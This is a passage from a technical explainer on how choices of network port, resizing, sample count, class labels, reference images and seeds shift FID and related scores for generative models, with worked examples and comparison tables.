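| StyleGAN2, LSUN Cat | 8.25 | 6.64 | −20% |
| BigGAN, FFHQ | 14.92 | 11.48 | −23% |
| U-Net GAN, FFHQ | 8.88 | 7.48 | −16% |
| BigGAN, CelebA | 4.54 | 3.70 | −19% |
| U-Net GAN, CelebA | 2.95 | 2.03 | −31% |
| BigGAN, COCO-Animals | 16.42 | 16.37 | −0.3% |
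| U-Net GAN, COCO-Animals | 13.96 | 13.73 | −1.6% |

The two programs may have scored different sets of 50,000 images from BigGAN and U-Net GAN, but this would probably make little difference. The StyleGAN2 scores are averages over ten evaluations with different random seeds, with standard deviations of only 0.03 to 0.05.

PyTorch's own network gave the lower FID in all eight cases, so a team that uses it and copies its rivals' TensorFlow scores will look better than it should. On CelebA, the best earlier result was an FID of 5.74 with the TensorFlow network. U-Net GAN beat that by 2.79 points using the same network, but with its PyTorch score of 2.03, the lead would have looked like 3.71 points. The U-Net GAN paper avoided this by using TensorFlow scores for its CelebA comparison.

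The shift in FID is nearly zero on COCO-Animals. The many animals in ImageNet probably don't explain this, since the LSUN Cat score moved by 20 percent. The IS of the same generators did not follow the changes in FID. On FFHQ, BigGAN's IS was 3.97 with one network and 3.96 with the other, although its FID differed by 3.4 points. On COCO-Animals, where the FIDs nearly agreed, U-Net GAN's IS was 12.29 with PyTorch's network and 11.77 with TensorFlow's.

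U-Net GAN beat BigGAN on every dataset under both networks. This fits the finding by Lucic and colleagues (2018) that changing the network alters FID values but leaves the order of the models roughly the same. *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance* argues that this probably holds only among networks trained to classify ImageNet, because its tests with CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions, did not always agree with the usual FID. Even among ImageNet classifiers, the order is reliable only when the same network scores every model. On FFHQ, U-Net GAN's lead over BigGAN is 6.04 points with the TensorFlow network and 4.00 with PyTorch's, so models with much closer scores could plausibly swap places.

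### Making a faithful port

A team that uses PyTorch can avoid most of these shifts by rebuilding the original network in PyTorch with the original weights. This port takes four steps.

1. Rebuild the architecture layer by layer, including any mistakes in the original.
2. Copy the weights from the TensorFlow file.
3. Feed the same inputs to both versions and compare the outputs at each stage.
4. Compute the final scores with both programs and compare those.

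Copying a trained network's weights from one framework to another preserves its outputs almost exactly. *Towards Migrating Neural Network Implementations* (2025) translated a range of networks between TensorFlow and PyTorch and compared their outputs on the same inputs. The largest difference was $5.96 \times 10^{-8}$, roughly the rounding error of 32-bit arithmetic for numbers near 1. Networks trained separately in the two frameworks reach slightly different accuracies, even with the same settings.

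Rebuilding the architecture is tricky because the 2015 network departs from the published design. According to comments in pytorch-fid's network code, a copy of which is on Hugging Face, the FID network has different weights and a slightly different structure from PyTorch's Inception. The code therefore builds PyTorch's version and then replaces the parts that differ. Other tools take their network from the same file, including IQA-PyTorch, a library of image-quality measures (*Source code for pyiqa.archs.inception*).

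The differences are in the pooling layers, which summarise each 3 by 3 neighbourhood in a grid of values. At the edge of the grid, the network fills the part of the neighbourhood that lies outside with zeros. The 2015 network leaves those zeros out of its averages, while PyTorch's version counts them. For example, if the four real cells in a corner neighbourhood all hold 9, the 2015 network computes 9 and PyTorch's computes 4. Near the end of Inception the grid is only 8 by 8, so 28 of its 64 cells lie on the edge. The 2015 network also takes the maximum of each neighbourhood in its last block, where the published design takes the average.

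torch-fidelity, a PyTorch package for computing IS, FID and related scores, publishes how closely each stage matches the original code. Its automated tests use fixed random subsets of 5,000 CIFAR-10 images.

| Stage | Relative error |
|---|---|
| Resizing | 0.00001 |
| A single convolution (Inception's basic layer type) | 0.0000001 |
| Whole network, from image to features | 0.0001 |
| Inception Score | 0.001 |
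| FID | 0.000001 |

At these tolerances, an IS of 10 could be off by 0.01, and an FID of 3 by 0.000003. Both errors are far smaller than the gaps in the tables above. FID has a tighter tolerance than the features it is computed from, probably because errors in individual features largely cancel when the program averages over thousands of images.

torch-fidelity matches the original TensorFlow code closely but not exactly, partly because of the hardware. It copies TensorFlow's bilinear resizing bit for bit on an ordinary processor, but tiny differences appear on a graphics processor (GPU), presumably because GPUs can multiply and add in one operation that rounds once instead of twice. The TensorFlow network's output can also vary between runs on the same input unless the user installs a package that prevents it, so an exact match is not always possible.

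### Precision and the matrix square root

Once the program has the features, it computes FID using two 2,048 by 2,048 covariance matrices. The formula includes the trace of the square root of their product, which equals the sum of the square roots of the product's eigenvalues. Many of these eigenvalues can be close to zero, especially when there are few images.

Square roots magnify errors near zero. Suppose rounding turns 1,000 eigenvalues that should be zero into $10^{-10}$. Their square roots are $10^{-5}$ each, which adds 0.01 to the trace, and the formula doubles that, so FID changes by 0.02. If the errors were $10^{-7}$, as they could be with 32-bit numbers, FID would change by about 0.6. 64-bit numbers are therefore safer for this step. In most cases, torch-fidelity reuses the original code for it and runs it on the CPU.

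Precision matters far more for some other scores, such as perceptual path length. This score, introduced with StyleGAN, measures how smoothly a generator's pictures change when its input changes. The program changes the input by a small step and divides the resulting change in the picture by the square of the step. For one CIFAR-10 generator and a step of 0.0001, torch-fidelity gives a score of 31.04 with 32-bit pixel values and 1146.89 after rounding the pixels to 256 levels. Rounding either hides a tiny change or turns it into a jump of a whole level, and the division then inflates the jumps. With a step of 0.1, the two scores are 11.33 and 11.34. FID has no such division, which helps explain why correct rounding barely changes it.

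### How closely ported programs agree in practice

Published comparisons mostly show small differences. *ContraGAN* (2020) scored its CIFAR-10 model at 10.304 with a PyTorch FID program and 10.308 with the TensorFlow one. On Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, the scores were 27.131 and 26.924, a gap of 0.8 percent.

The developers of latent diffusion, the design behind Stable Diffusion, scored their models in 2021 with both torch-fidelity and the script from ADM, and most results agreed. An ImageNet model scored 7.76 with one and 7.77 with the other, while a model of bedroom pictures scored 2.95 and 3.0. The bedroom gap is nearly 2 percent, slightly more than the 1.3 percent variation that Dufour and colleagues measured between equally good models, but much smaller than most of the gaps between TensorFlow's network and PyTorch's own.

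AlphaNeural's *python fid*, a copy of the documentation for pytorch-fid, reports an absolute error of 0.08 and a relative error of 0.0009 on pictures from a GAN trained on LSUN, which implies an FID of around 90. An error of 0.08 is negligible at that level, but it would matter for a model that scores 3. The documentation attributes the remaining differences to resizing and the numerical libraries. *Diagnosing and Enhancing VAE Models* (2019) also found that pytorch-fid could give different values from the TensorFlow code, and used the TensorFlow code for all its scores.

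The port has since become a standard itself. *Marginal Matching Does Not License Factorized Sampling* (2026) calls pytorch-fid the reference implementation and treats its weights as necessary for comparable scores. This is right about the weights, but pytorch-fid resizes images differently from the original code, so scores from the two can differ slightly even when both use the 2015 weights.

### The same problem in video and audio

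*Towards Accurate Generative Models of Video* (2018) introduced the Fréchet Video Distance (FVD), which takes its features from I3D, a network that recognises actions in short clips. I3D, like Inception, exists in several versions. *StyleGAN-V* (2021) found that the weights in the official FVD code differ from those in I3D's official release, and its team exported the FVD weights to PyTorch to get an exact match. *PV3D* (2022) used a PyTorch checkpoint from another project, VideoGPT.

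FVD also varies with how the evaluator prepares the clips. *StyleGAN-V* scored one trained model of face videos at 76.8 with its recommended procedure. Shrinking all the videos to 128 pixels first lowered the score to 38.9, while taking the opening frames of each real video instead of a random stretch raised it to 91.6. These two changes had little effect on videos of moving skies, but taking only every eighth frame raised the score for those from 62.0 to 90.2. Papers still use different procedures. *JVT* (2026) reports FVD from both 2,048 and 10,000 generated videos because its competitors use different numbers of videos.

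Changing the network changes which faults the score detects. *On the Content Bias in Fréchet Video Distance* (2024) distorted real videos either identically on every frame or differently from frame to frame, which caused flicker. FVD with I3D barely penalised the flicker, while FVD with another video network, VideoMAE-v2, did. *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?* attributes this difference to the feature spaces. Directions related to appearance account for more of the distance than directions related to flicker in I3D's feature space, and for less in VideoMAE-v2's. Some researchers have switched to VideoMAE features, as in *Improving Video Diffusion Transformer Training by Multi-Feature Fusion and Alignment* (2025), so their FVD scores are not comparable with those from I3D.

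In audio, the name Fréchet Audio Distance (FAD) does not identify the scoring network. *Fréchet Audio Distance* (2018) defined it with VGGish, a sound classifier that turns each one-second window into 128 features. *AG-REPA* (2026) still uses VGGish, after resampling the audio to 16 kHz, while *Audio-to-Audio via Diffusion Warm Initialization* (2026) uses LAION-CLAP, a network that matches sounds with text. *AudioGAR* (2026) names the distance more clearly, using "FAD" with VGGish and "FD" with a third network, PANNs. *Correlation of Fréchet Audio Distance With Human Perception of Environmental Audio* (2024) found that the choice of network also affects how well the distance agrees with human listeners.

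## Fixing the number of images, the reference set and the class labels

Two teams can resize images identically, use the same copy of Inception and still publish different scores for the same generator. FID falls as the number of generated images grows, even if the generator doesn't change. In *Same Tokenizer, Better Tokens*, Kubaty, Tabor and Struski (2026) calculated that the limited number of images accounts for 0.57 of one ImageNet model's FID-50K of 5.20. FID also depends on the class labels, the real images used as the reference, and whether the team reports one set of samples or the best of several.

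### Why fewer images give a higher FID

FID can't be negative. A perfect generator would have a true FID of zero, but the mean and covariance of any finite batch of its images would differ slightly from the real ones, so the computed score would be above zero. Larger batches bring the score closer to zero. *Demystifying MMD GANs* (Bińkowski, Sutherland and colleagues, 2018) showed this with real photographs by comparing CIFAR-10's test images with its training images. Even with all 10,000 test images, the FID was about 8.1 and still falling as images were added.

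To see where the excess comes from, suppose a feature equals 1 or −1 with equal probability, so its true mean is 0. With two images, the sample mean is 1 or −1 half the time and 0 otherwise, so its square is 0.5 on average, although the square of the true mean is 0. With four images the average square is 0.25, and with $N$ images it is $1/N$.

Errors in the estimated covariances raise FID much more than errors in the means, because 2,048 features have about 2.1 million distinct variances and covariances to estimate. If the features were independent Gaussians with variance 1, using 50,000 images would add 0.04 to FID through the means and 21 through the covariances. Inception's features vary much less, so the actual excess is below one point, but nearly all of it still comes from the covariances.

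Chong and Forsyth (2019), in *Effectively Unbiased FID and Inception Score and where to find them*, derived how this finite-sample bias depends on the number of images. FID is a smooth function $G$ of averages over the generated images. An average over $N$ images misses its true value $I$ by a random error $\xi$, and

$$G(I+\xi) \approx G(I) + \xi\,G'(I) + \tfrac{1}{2}\xi^2 G''(I).$$

Over many repetitions $\xi$ averages zero, so the middle term disappears. But $\xi^2$ is never negative, and its average is proportional to $1/N$. This gives

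$$\mathrm{FID}_N \approx \mathrm{FID}_\infty + \frac{a}{N},$$

where $\mathrm{FID}_\infty$ is the score that infinitely many images would give. The number $a$ depends on how much the generator's images vary, so it can differ from model to model.

### When the bias changes the ranking

Suppose model A has $\mathrm{FID}_\infty = 2.00$ and $a = 40{,}000$, and model B has $\mathrm{FID}_\infty = 2.10$ and $a = 30{,}000$. At 50,000 images, A scores 2.80 and B scores 2.70, so B ranks first even though A has the lower $\mathrm{FID}_\infty$. A scores lower than B only above 100,000 images. Using the same number of images for both models therefore doesn't guarantee the correct ranking.

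Chong and Forsyth separately trained two GANs of identical design and found that which one had the better FID depended on the number of images. They concluded that nobody should compare generators by FID at any fixed number of images. Bińkowski and colleagues constructed an artificial example with 2,048 features in which FID from 50,000 samples reliably gave the wrong ranking. They also warned that repeated scores differ very little even when all are far from the true value, so a small spread can mislead researchers.

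Recent measurements suggest that the danger is smaller for current ImageNet models. *Sample-Optimal Estimation of the Fréchet Inception Distance* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested seven generators, including GANs, diffusion models and autoregressive models, which build an image piece by piece. FID-50K was too high by 0.63 on average, with a standard deviation of only 0.027 across the seven. That average corresponds to an $a$ of about 31,000. Kubaty and colleagues got 34,131 for an autoregressive model with random class labels.

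The comparison in *Is Monotonic Sampling Necessary in Diffusion Models?* gives a similar value of $a$. The formula implies that FID-25K exceeds FID-50K by $a/25{,}000 - a/50{,}000 = a/50{,}000$, so the average gap of 0.66 means $a$ is about 33,000. The ranking held at both sizes, but the gap's standard deviation was 0.16, so two models 0.1 apart could easily have swapped ranks.

Chong and Forsyth's advice is therefore too strict for models half a point apart on ImageNet, but it still holds for gaps of a few hundredths. The bias also makes up a larger share of the score as generators improve, because it stays at about 0.6 while $\mathrm{FID}_\infty$ shrinks.

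### Extrapolating to infinitely many images

Because the bias is proportional to $1/N$, an evaluator can estimate it from smaller batches and subtract it. Chong and Forsyth do this in four steps.

1. Generate 50,000 images and compute their Inception features once.
2. Draw subsets of 15 sizes, evenly spaced from 5,000 to 50,000.
3. Compute the FID of each subset against the same reference statistics.
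4. Plot the scores against $1/N$, fit a straight line and read off its value at $1/N = 0$.

Two sizes are enough for a rough estimate. By the formula, $\mathrm{FID}_\infty$ lies as far below FID-50K as FID-50K lies below FID-25K.

Nobody can generate infinitely many images, so Chong and Forsyth tested the line by using it to predict FID-100K from 50,000 images and comparing the prediction with the real FID-100K. The predictions were accurate over 50 runs. Sizes evenly spaced in $N$ worked better than sizes evenly spaced in $1/N$, which put most of the points at small sizes, where FID is noisier. They also replaced the generators' random input vectors with a Sobol sequence, which covers the space more evenly. For BigGAN on ImageNet, this reduced the standard deviation of FID-50K from 0.056 to 0.042.

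The straight-line fit fails when there are fewer images than features. *CompDiff enables fair and zero shot medical image generation across demographic intersections* (2026) scored images separately for small patient groups, using a variant of FID with 2,048 features. Extrapolating from 150 images closed only 36 percent of the gap to the score from the full group. At such small sample sizes, the bias rose about three times as steeply as the fitted line. The paper reports the corrected scores only as a check on the uncorrected ones.

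### The Kernel Inception Distance

Bińkowski and colleagues proved that no unbiased estimator of FID exists, so they proposed a different distance, the Kernel Inception Distance (KID). It uses the same Inception features but compares images in pairs. The similarity of two images with features $x$ and $y$ is

$$k(x,y) = \Big(\tfrac{1}{d}\,x^\top y + 1\Big)^3,$$

where $d = 2048$. For $m$ generated images $x_i$ and $n$ real images $y_j$,

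$$\mathrm{KID} = \frac{\sum_{i\neq j} k(x_i,x_j)}{m(m-1)} + \frac{\sum_{i\neq j} k(y_i,y_j)}{n(n-1)} - \frac{2\sum_{i,j} k(x_i,y_j)}{mn}.$$

The first term is the average similarity between two generated images, the second is the average similarity between two real images, and the third is twice the average similarity between a generated image and a real one. If the two sets come from the same distribution, the three terms cancel on average.

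KID is unbiased because its sums don't pair any image with itself. In the earlier example with a feature of 1 or −1, the squared average of two images had an expected value of 0.5 instead of 0. That square includes the products $x_1x_1$ and $x_2x_2$, which always equal 1. The product $x_1x_2$ is 1 half the time and −1 the other half, so it averages 0, the correct value. Because KID leaves out the products of an image with itself, it can be slightly negative when two sets are very close.

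Bińkowski and colleagues measured an FID of 2.49 and a KID of 0.000 between two sets of 25,000 real bedroom photographs from the LSUN collection. KID also doesn't treat the features as Gaussian, which matters because typically about 2 percent of Inception's features are exactly zero. Its cubic kernel compares the features' skewness as well as their means and covariances.

The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of images, so Bińkowski and colleagues recommend averaging KID over small subsets. They used 100 subsets of 1,000 images in their experiments. Chong and Forsyth wrote in 2019 that KID had not caught on, probably because it varies more from one set of samples to the next. *Rethinking FID* (Jayasumana, 2024) recommends the same kind of distance on CLIP features, because it is unbiased and needs fewer images.

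KID and FID often rank two sets of images in the same order. Kubaty and colleagues compared two ways of compressing and restoring photographs with twelve pretrained image tokenizers, networks that turn pictures into short sequences of codes. Switching from one method to the other lowered FID for eleven tokenizers and raised it for one, and KID moved in the same direction as FID for all twelve.

### Newer estimators of FID

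Chen and colleagues studied how many images are needed to estimate FID to a given accuracy, assuming that the features are Gaussian and the real images' statistics are known exactly. For $d$ features, the number grows like $d^2$ with the ordinary method, like $d^{3/2}$ with Chong and Forsyth's linear extrapolation, and like $d$ with a new estimator, Relative Taylor Debiasing (RTD). They proved that no method can improve on growth proportional to $d$.

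RTD uses some of the images to roughly estimate the covariance. It then writes the remaining error in FID as a series of correction terms and estimates each one from separate batches of images. The errors it multiplies together come from independent batches, so they average out, as they do when KID uses $x_1x_2$ instead of $x_1x_1$.

Their other estimator, VALE, extends Chong and Forsyth's method. It fits a curve with extra terms such as $1/N^2$ instead of a straight line, and gives less weight to the noisier scores from small subsets.

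Chen and colleagues generated 550,000 images from each of the seven ImageNet models. They used 300,000 of each model's images to compute a stand-in for the true FID and tested the estimators on the rest. The table shows the average error against a stand-in computed with RTD.

| Generated images | Ordinary FID | Chong and Forsyth's line | VALE with a $1/N^2$ term | RTD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3.59 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 101.59 |
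| 20,000 | 1.72 | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.49 |
| 30,000 | 1.11 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.15 |
| 50,000 | 0.63 | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.08 |

With 10,000 images, VALE is about as accurate as Chong and Forsyth's line with 50,000. RTD is the most accurate at 50,000 but useless at 10,000, where its error exceeds 100 points. RTD produced the stand-in, which could favour it, but RTD also had the lowest error at 50,000 images when the other two methods produced the stand-ins. With features from DINOv2, a network trained without labels, VALE did better.

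In a harder artificial test, Chen and colleagues drew 100,000 samples with 5,000 features, where the true distance was 5. The ordinary method gave 37.9, the straight-line fit gave −9.1, which is impossible for a distance, and RTD gave 4.9.

All these methods take two seconds or less once the features have been computed, so using one adds almost no time to an evaluation. But published tables contain ordinary FID-50K, and a corrected score looks about 0.6 better than an uncorrected one. A paper that reports a corrected FID therefore has to report the ordinary one as well.

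### Splits and the Inception Score

The Inception Score has the opposite bias and comes out too low when there are too few images. By chance, a small batch contains too many images of some classes and too few of others, so it looks less varied than the generator's output as a whole.

Suppose a generator produces two classes with equal probability, and Inception classifies every image with certainty. The true IS is 2. A group of two images scores 2 if their classes differ and 1 if they match, so the average is 1.5. With groups of four, the average is about 1.75.

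The usual code divides the images into ten groups of 5,000, called splits, and scores each separately. With 1,000 classes, each split has about five images per class. If Inception were always certain and the generator covered all the classes equally, the true IS would be 1,000, but a split of 5,000 would give about 900 and a single group of 50,000 about 990. The effect is smaller in practice because Inception's predictions are less certain. Averaging over more splits of the same size reduces the random variation but not this bias. Two papers can therefore both report "IS from 50,000 images" and get different scores because one used ten splits and the other used one.

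Chong and Forsyth found that IS, like FID, is nearly linear in $1/N$, so the same extrapolation works, but IS is noisier. BigGAN's IS from 5,000 images averaged 92.96 with a standard deviation of 2.1, or 2.3 percent, while the standard deviation of its FID-50K was 0.6 percent.

The order of the images can affect IS if the code splits them into groups in file order. In a folder sorted by class, each of the ten groups would contain only 100 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so none could score above 100. Along with the different network weights, this may help explain why Barratt and Sharma's IS for ImageNet photographs was so much lower than Kang and colleagues'.

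### Balanced and random class labels

Some ImageNet papers choose class labels at random, while others use class-balanced sampling, with exactly 50 images per class. *Diffusion Transformers with Representation Autoencoders* names several published models that follow each convention, and reports that balanced labels lowered the FID of every method it tested. Kubaty and colleagues put the reduction at about 0.1, while *AlphaFlow* reports the reduction of up to 10 percent mentioned earlier.

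With random labels, the number of images per class averages 50 but has a standard deviation of about 7, so some classes get fewer than 35 images and others more than 65. These uneven counts change the covariance of the whole batch, because images from different classes have different features. In the model that Kubaty and colleagues studied, differences between classes accounted for 46 percent of the variation in the generated images' features. Balanced labels remove the randomness in the counts and leave only the variation within each class.

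Kubaty and colleagues split $a$ into these two parts for LlamaGen GPT-B, an autoregressive ImageNet model. The value of $a$ was 34,131 for random labels and 28,652 for balanced labels. At 50,000 images, the bias is

$$\frac{34{,}131}{50{,}000} = 0.68 \quad\text{(random)}, \qquad \frac{28{,}652}{50{,}000} = 0.57 \quad\text{(balanced)}.$$

The model's measured FID-50K with balanced labels was 5.20, so $\mathrm{FID}_\infty$ is $5.20 - 0.57 = 4.63$. With random labels, the formula predicts an FID-50K of 5.31, and 99 percent of the 0.11 gap comes from the covariances. Kubaty and colleagues didn't run the random-label case at 50,000 images, but they tested the formula on subsets of 10,000, where it predicted a gap of 0.438 between random and balanced subsets and the measured gap was 0.458.

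Subtracting each convention's own bias gives 4.63 in both cases, since $5.31 - 0.68$ is also 4.63. Extrapolation therefore removes the difference between the conventions, but only if the evaluator chooses class counts for the subsets the same way as for the full set. Random subsets of a balanced set have uneven class counts, which makes the fitted line too steep. By the same formula, the extrapolated score would be about 0.11 too low.

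Random variation in the class counts is enough to explain the gap. *Diffusion Transformers with Representation Autoencoders* suggests another possible explanation, that balanced labels come closer to the true label distribution, which is not uniform because ImageNet's training classes have between about 732 and 1,300 images. But both conventions give every class the same expected number of images, so both differ from the true proportions in the same way. Kubaty and colleagues also found a gap of 0.10 when they compared real validation photographs with the validation set's own statistics, where no such mismatch exists.

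A reduction of 0.11 is about 2 percent of a score of 5.2, but 10 percent of a score near 1.1. The scores in *AlphaFlow* are larger. Its baseline, MeanFlow, scored 3.33 with one generation step and 2.26 with two, both with balanced labels, so a reduction of 0.11 would be only 3 to 5 percent. The 10 percent reduction probably reflects a larger $a$ or an unlucky random draw.

*AlphaFlow* also reports FDD and FCD, which apply the Fréchet formula to features from DINOv2 and CLIP. Balanced labels barely changed either score. The paper gives no reason, but measurements by Chen and colleagues suggest that the labels' effect is small relative to the scores. At 50,000 images, the total bias was about 7 points with DINOv2, where MeanFlow scores between 106 and 183, and 0.23 with CLIP, where it scores between 2.4 and 3.3. If the labels cause about a sixth of the bias, as they do with Inception, balancing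 them would change either score by less than 2 percent. Kubaty and colleagues found that balancing the labels also has a smaller effect on FID, about 0.03, with 100 classes instead of 1,000.

*AlphaFlow* treats random labels as the standard, but says balanced labels may be the more reasonable choice because they reduce random variation. Balanced labels give a better measurement because the score is closer to $\mathrm{FID}_\infty$. However, comparing one model's balanced score with another's random score is unfair, since it favours the balanced model by 0.11 or more.

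### Which real images serve as the reference

The label FID-50K specifies the number of generated images but not the number of real ones, although estimating statistics from a limited number of real images also biases the score. For the small patient groups in *CompDiff enables fair and zero shot medical image generation across demographic intersections*, the real images contributed about 1.5 times as much bias as the generated ones. ImageNet's training set has about 1.28 million images, so using it as the reference adds little bias. The validation set, which models don't see in training, has only 50,000 images and adds more.

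The choice between training and validation images can also change which model looks better. Kubaty and colleagues trained two versions of LlamaGen GPT-B on the same photographs. One used the standard method of turning images into codes, and the other used RecaP, their new method, which picks codes that are easier to predict. Each FID in the table is an average over three training runs. An epoch is one pass through the training set.

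| Training | Reference | Standard codes | RecaP codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 epochs | training images | 6.90 | 5.77 |
| 100 epochs | validation images | 6.79 | 6.19 |
| 300 epochs | training images | 5.92 | 5.21 |
| 300 epochs | validation images | 6.03 | 6.09 |

After 300 epochs, RecaP leads by 0.7 points when the reference set is the training images but has no lead when it is the validation images. A paper that followed the usual convention of using only training images would have reported a clear improvement.

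The smaller size of the validation set doesn't seem to explain this. In a version with 100 ImageNet classes, the validation reference had only 5,000 images, and RecaP's lead fell from 1.15 to 0.60. When Kubaty and colleagues used ten separate subsets of 5,000 training images as the reference instead, the lead was 1.18, so the difference comes from which images the reference set contains.

One possible reason is that a generator can get closer to its own training images without getting closer to photographs in general. Among the 300-epoch models, RecaP's images were on average slightly nearer to the training images than the standard model's were. Kubaty and colleagues found very few near-copies from either model, 0.008 percent of RecaP's images and 0.015 percent of the standard model's, so outright copying is not the explanation.

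The reference also affects how researchers tune a model. Guidance is a setting that makes images match their class more strongly, but usually reduces variety. For each run, Kubaty and colleagues chose the guidance setting that gave the best FID against training images. After 100 epochs, this was 2.5 for two of the three standard models. Against validation images, those two scored 7.99 and 7.64 at 2.5, but 6.83 and 6.72 at 2.0. Choosing the setting with training images and then scoring against validation images therefore made their FID about one point worse.

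Training images are still worth using because they keep a score comparable with published ones. Adding a validation score takes very little extra computation, because the generated images and their features already exist.

### Reporting the best of several draws

A team that publishes the lowest FID from several sets of images gains more when the score varies more between sets. Chong and Forsyth generated 50 sets from each of five GANs and found standard deviations in FID between 0.04 and 0.06.

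If scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.05, the lowest of three is on average 0.04 below the mean, and the lowest of ten is 0.08 below it. These differences are small, but they always lower the reported score and add to the effects of the other choices. A team that uses balanced labels and reports the lowest of three sets would score about 0.15 better than a team that uses random labels and reports one set, even if their models were identical. The variation between sampling seeds can also be larger in individual cases. When Kubaty and colleagues repeated their scoring with a second seed, one model's FID changed by 0.11.

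The mean score over several sets of generated images doesn't tend to improve as more sets are drawn, and the standard deviation shows how much the score depends on which images were sampled. The standard deviation doesn't include the larger variation between training runs, because measuring that requires retraining the model.

Researchers also pick the best of several results when they tune guidance or choose a training snapshot. This is legitimate, but the best score is partly luck, so it shouldn't be the one they report. Kubaty and colleagues compared five guidance settings on 10,000 images each, then generated 50,000 new images with a different sampling seed for the final score. A lucky set of images could affect their choice of setting but couldn't lower the published score.

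## Judging whether a gap between two published scores is real

Judging whether one model really beats another takes six checks. The reader has to rule out differences in how the two teams computed their scores, then ask whether chance could explain the remaining gap.

1. Find the code behind each score. Faithful copies of the original Inception network usually agree to within 2 percent, but PyTorch's own network can lower FID by 30 percent, and mismatched resizing can more than double it.
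2. Compare the number of generated images, and make sure that neither team reports an extrapolated FID.
3. Compare the reference sets. The usual choice for ImageNet is the training images.
4. Compare the class labels, which may be random or balanced.
5. Compare how the teams generated their images and picked the number to publish. This includes the guidance strength, the sampler (the procedure that turns noise into an image) and whether the score is a mean or the best of several.
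6. Compare the remaining gap with the random variation between training runs. If each score comes from one run, a gap below about 3.6 percent of the FID could easily be luck.

When one of these settings differs between two scores, it is best to find a paper that scored both models the same way. If there isn't one, a reader can roughly correct for the class labels and the number of images, because these shift ImageNet scores by fairly stable amounts. Resizing and network weights shift scores by amounts that depend on the dataset, so the comparison is inconclusive if either differs.

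### How result tables mix protocols

Most comparison tables collect scores from many papers, so one column can mix several protocols. The tables in *Adversarial Flow Models* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) are an example. Lin and colleagues scored their own ImageNet generators with balanced labels, which they say may give an advantage of 0.1 over random ones. Many earlier papers don't state their protocol in detail, so Lin and colleagues used a paper's balanced score if it explicitly gave one and its original score otherwise.

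*Guiding a Diffusion Transformer with the Internal Dynamics of Itself* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2025) has a table that lists REPA and REPA-E, two related methods for training diffusion models, under each convention, along with three other models. All the scores in the table use guidance. The effect shows up in the entries for REPA, which has an FID of 1.42, and REPA-E, which has 1.12, a gap of 0.30.

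| Model | FID, random labels | FID, balanced labels | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| REPA | 1.42 | 1.29 | −0.13 |
| LightningDiT | 1.35 | 1.28 | −0.07 |
| RAE | 1.28 | 1.13 | −0.15 |
| REPA-E | 1.26 | 1.15 | −0.11 |
| LightningDiT with internal guidance | 1.19 | 1.07 | −0.12 |

REPA-E leads REPA by 0.16 with random labels and by 0.14 with balanced ones. About half of the 0.30 gap in Lin and colleagues' table therefore probably comes from comparing a score from random labels with one from balanced labels.

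RAE, the model from *Diffusion Transformers with Representation Autoencoders*, trails REPA-E by 0.02 with random labels and leads it by 0.02 with balanced ones. Neither ranking means much, since both gaps are under 2 percent of the score. Switching from random to balanced labels lowers scores by 0.07 to 0.15, and by as little as 0.06 in Zhou and colleagues' results without guidance. A reader who subtracts 0.11 from a random-label score to estimate the balanced-label one could therefore be off by about 0.05.

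Some gaps are too large for the protocol to matter. Lin and colleagues' best standard-depth model scores 2.38 with one generation step, against 2.81 for the XL/2 model from *AlphaFlow* after 240 epochs of training. Both scores use balanced labels. The 15 percent gap is far larger than chance or differences between faithful copies of the scoring network would normally produce.

A paper can use two protocols without harm if nobody compares scores across them. *Information-Theoretic Classifier-Free Guidance with Adaptive Schedule Optimization* (2026) tests ways of varying guidance during generation on two ImageNet models. It scores DiT-XL/2 with ADM's TensorFlow code and EDM2-S with NVIDIA's PyTorch copy of the 2015 network. It uses the same code for every guidance method on a given model, so readers can compare methods within each model but shouldn't compare DiT-XL/2's FID with EDM2-S's.

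### How much FID changes when a team retrains the same model

Even when the protocols match, two equally good models can score differently by chance. Dufour and colleagues trained 25 copies of one diffusion model, and the spread of their scores shows how large that difference can be. The model was SiT-B/2, the second smallest of the four SiT sizes (S, B, L and XL). Each copy trained for 400,000 steps on ImageNet at 256 pixels and generated ten sets of 50,000 images without guidance. The mean FID was 34.74.

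Dufour and colleagues separated the variation caused by retraining from the variation caused by drawing new images. The standard deviation between sets of images from the same trained model was 0.14. To isolate the effect of training, they averaged each model's ten scores and took the standard deviation of the 25 averages, which was 0.44. Retraining therefore changed FID 3.2 times as much as drawing new images did.

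A typical paper reports a score from one training run and one set of sampled images, so both training and sampling add variation. Their variances add, which gives a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.44^2 + 0.14^2} = 0.46$. Averaging the scores of ten sets of images from the same model would only reduce this to 0.44. An error bar from repeated sampling therefore leaves out the variation from training, which is most of the total.

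Dufour and colleagues traced the training variation to three uses of random numbers by varying each one while fixing the other two. The standard deviation was 0.34 when they varied the noise added to the images at every training step, 0.29 when they varied the initial weights and 0.22 when they varied the order of the training images. If these effects were independent, they would combine to 0.50, more than the 0.44 measured when all three varied.

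The effects overlap because initial weights that work well in one run can work badly in another. A further experiment combined ten sets of initial weights with 15 pairings of image order and noise. The set with the best average FID came first in only 5 of the 15 pairings. A team therefore can't rely on one lucky set of initial weights in later experiments.

### Retraining with identical seeds

Training one model on several GPUs can also introduce randomness, because the GPUs may add up numbers in a different order each time and so produce different rounding errors. To measure this effect, Dufour and colleagues trained 24 copies of a model with the same initial weights, image order and noise. The final weights still differed by about 5 to 6 percent of their overall size, but the standard deviation of the copies' average FIDs was only 0.047.

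Even that figure is still mostly sampling variation. Scores for different sets of images from one of these models had a standard deviation of 0.119, so averages over ten sets would vary by $0.119/\sqrt{10} = 0.038$ even if all the models were equally good. Removing this sampling variation leaves about 0.03 from the hardware, less than a tenth of the variation from retraining.

This control justifies attributing the 0.44 to the random numbers. It also means that others can closely reproduce a team's FID if the team publishes its seeds and code. Reproducing the score doesn't show that the method is better, though, because the seed may have been lucky.

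### Larger models, longer training and tuned guidance

Dufour and colleagues also trained 19 to 25 copies of each SiT size for 2 million steps and scored them every 100,000 steps from step 200,000. The table gives the results at the end of training. The coefficient of variation is the standard deviation divided by the mean.

| Model | Mean FID | Standard deviation between runs | Coefficient of variation |
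|---|---|---|---|
| SiT-S/2 | 41.1 | 0.31 | 0.74% |
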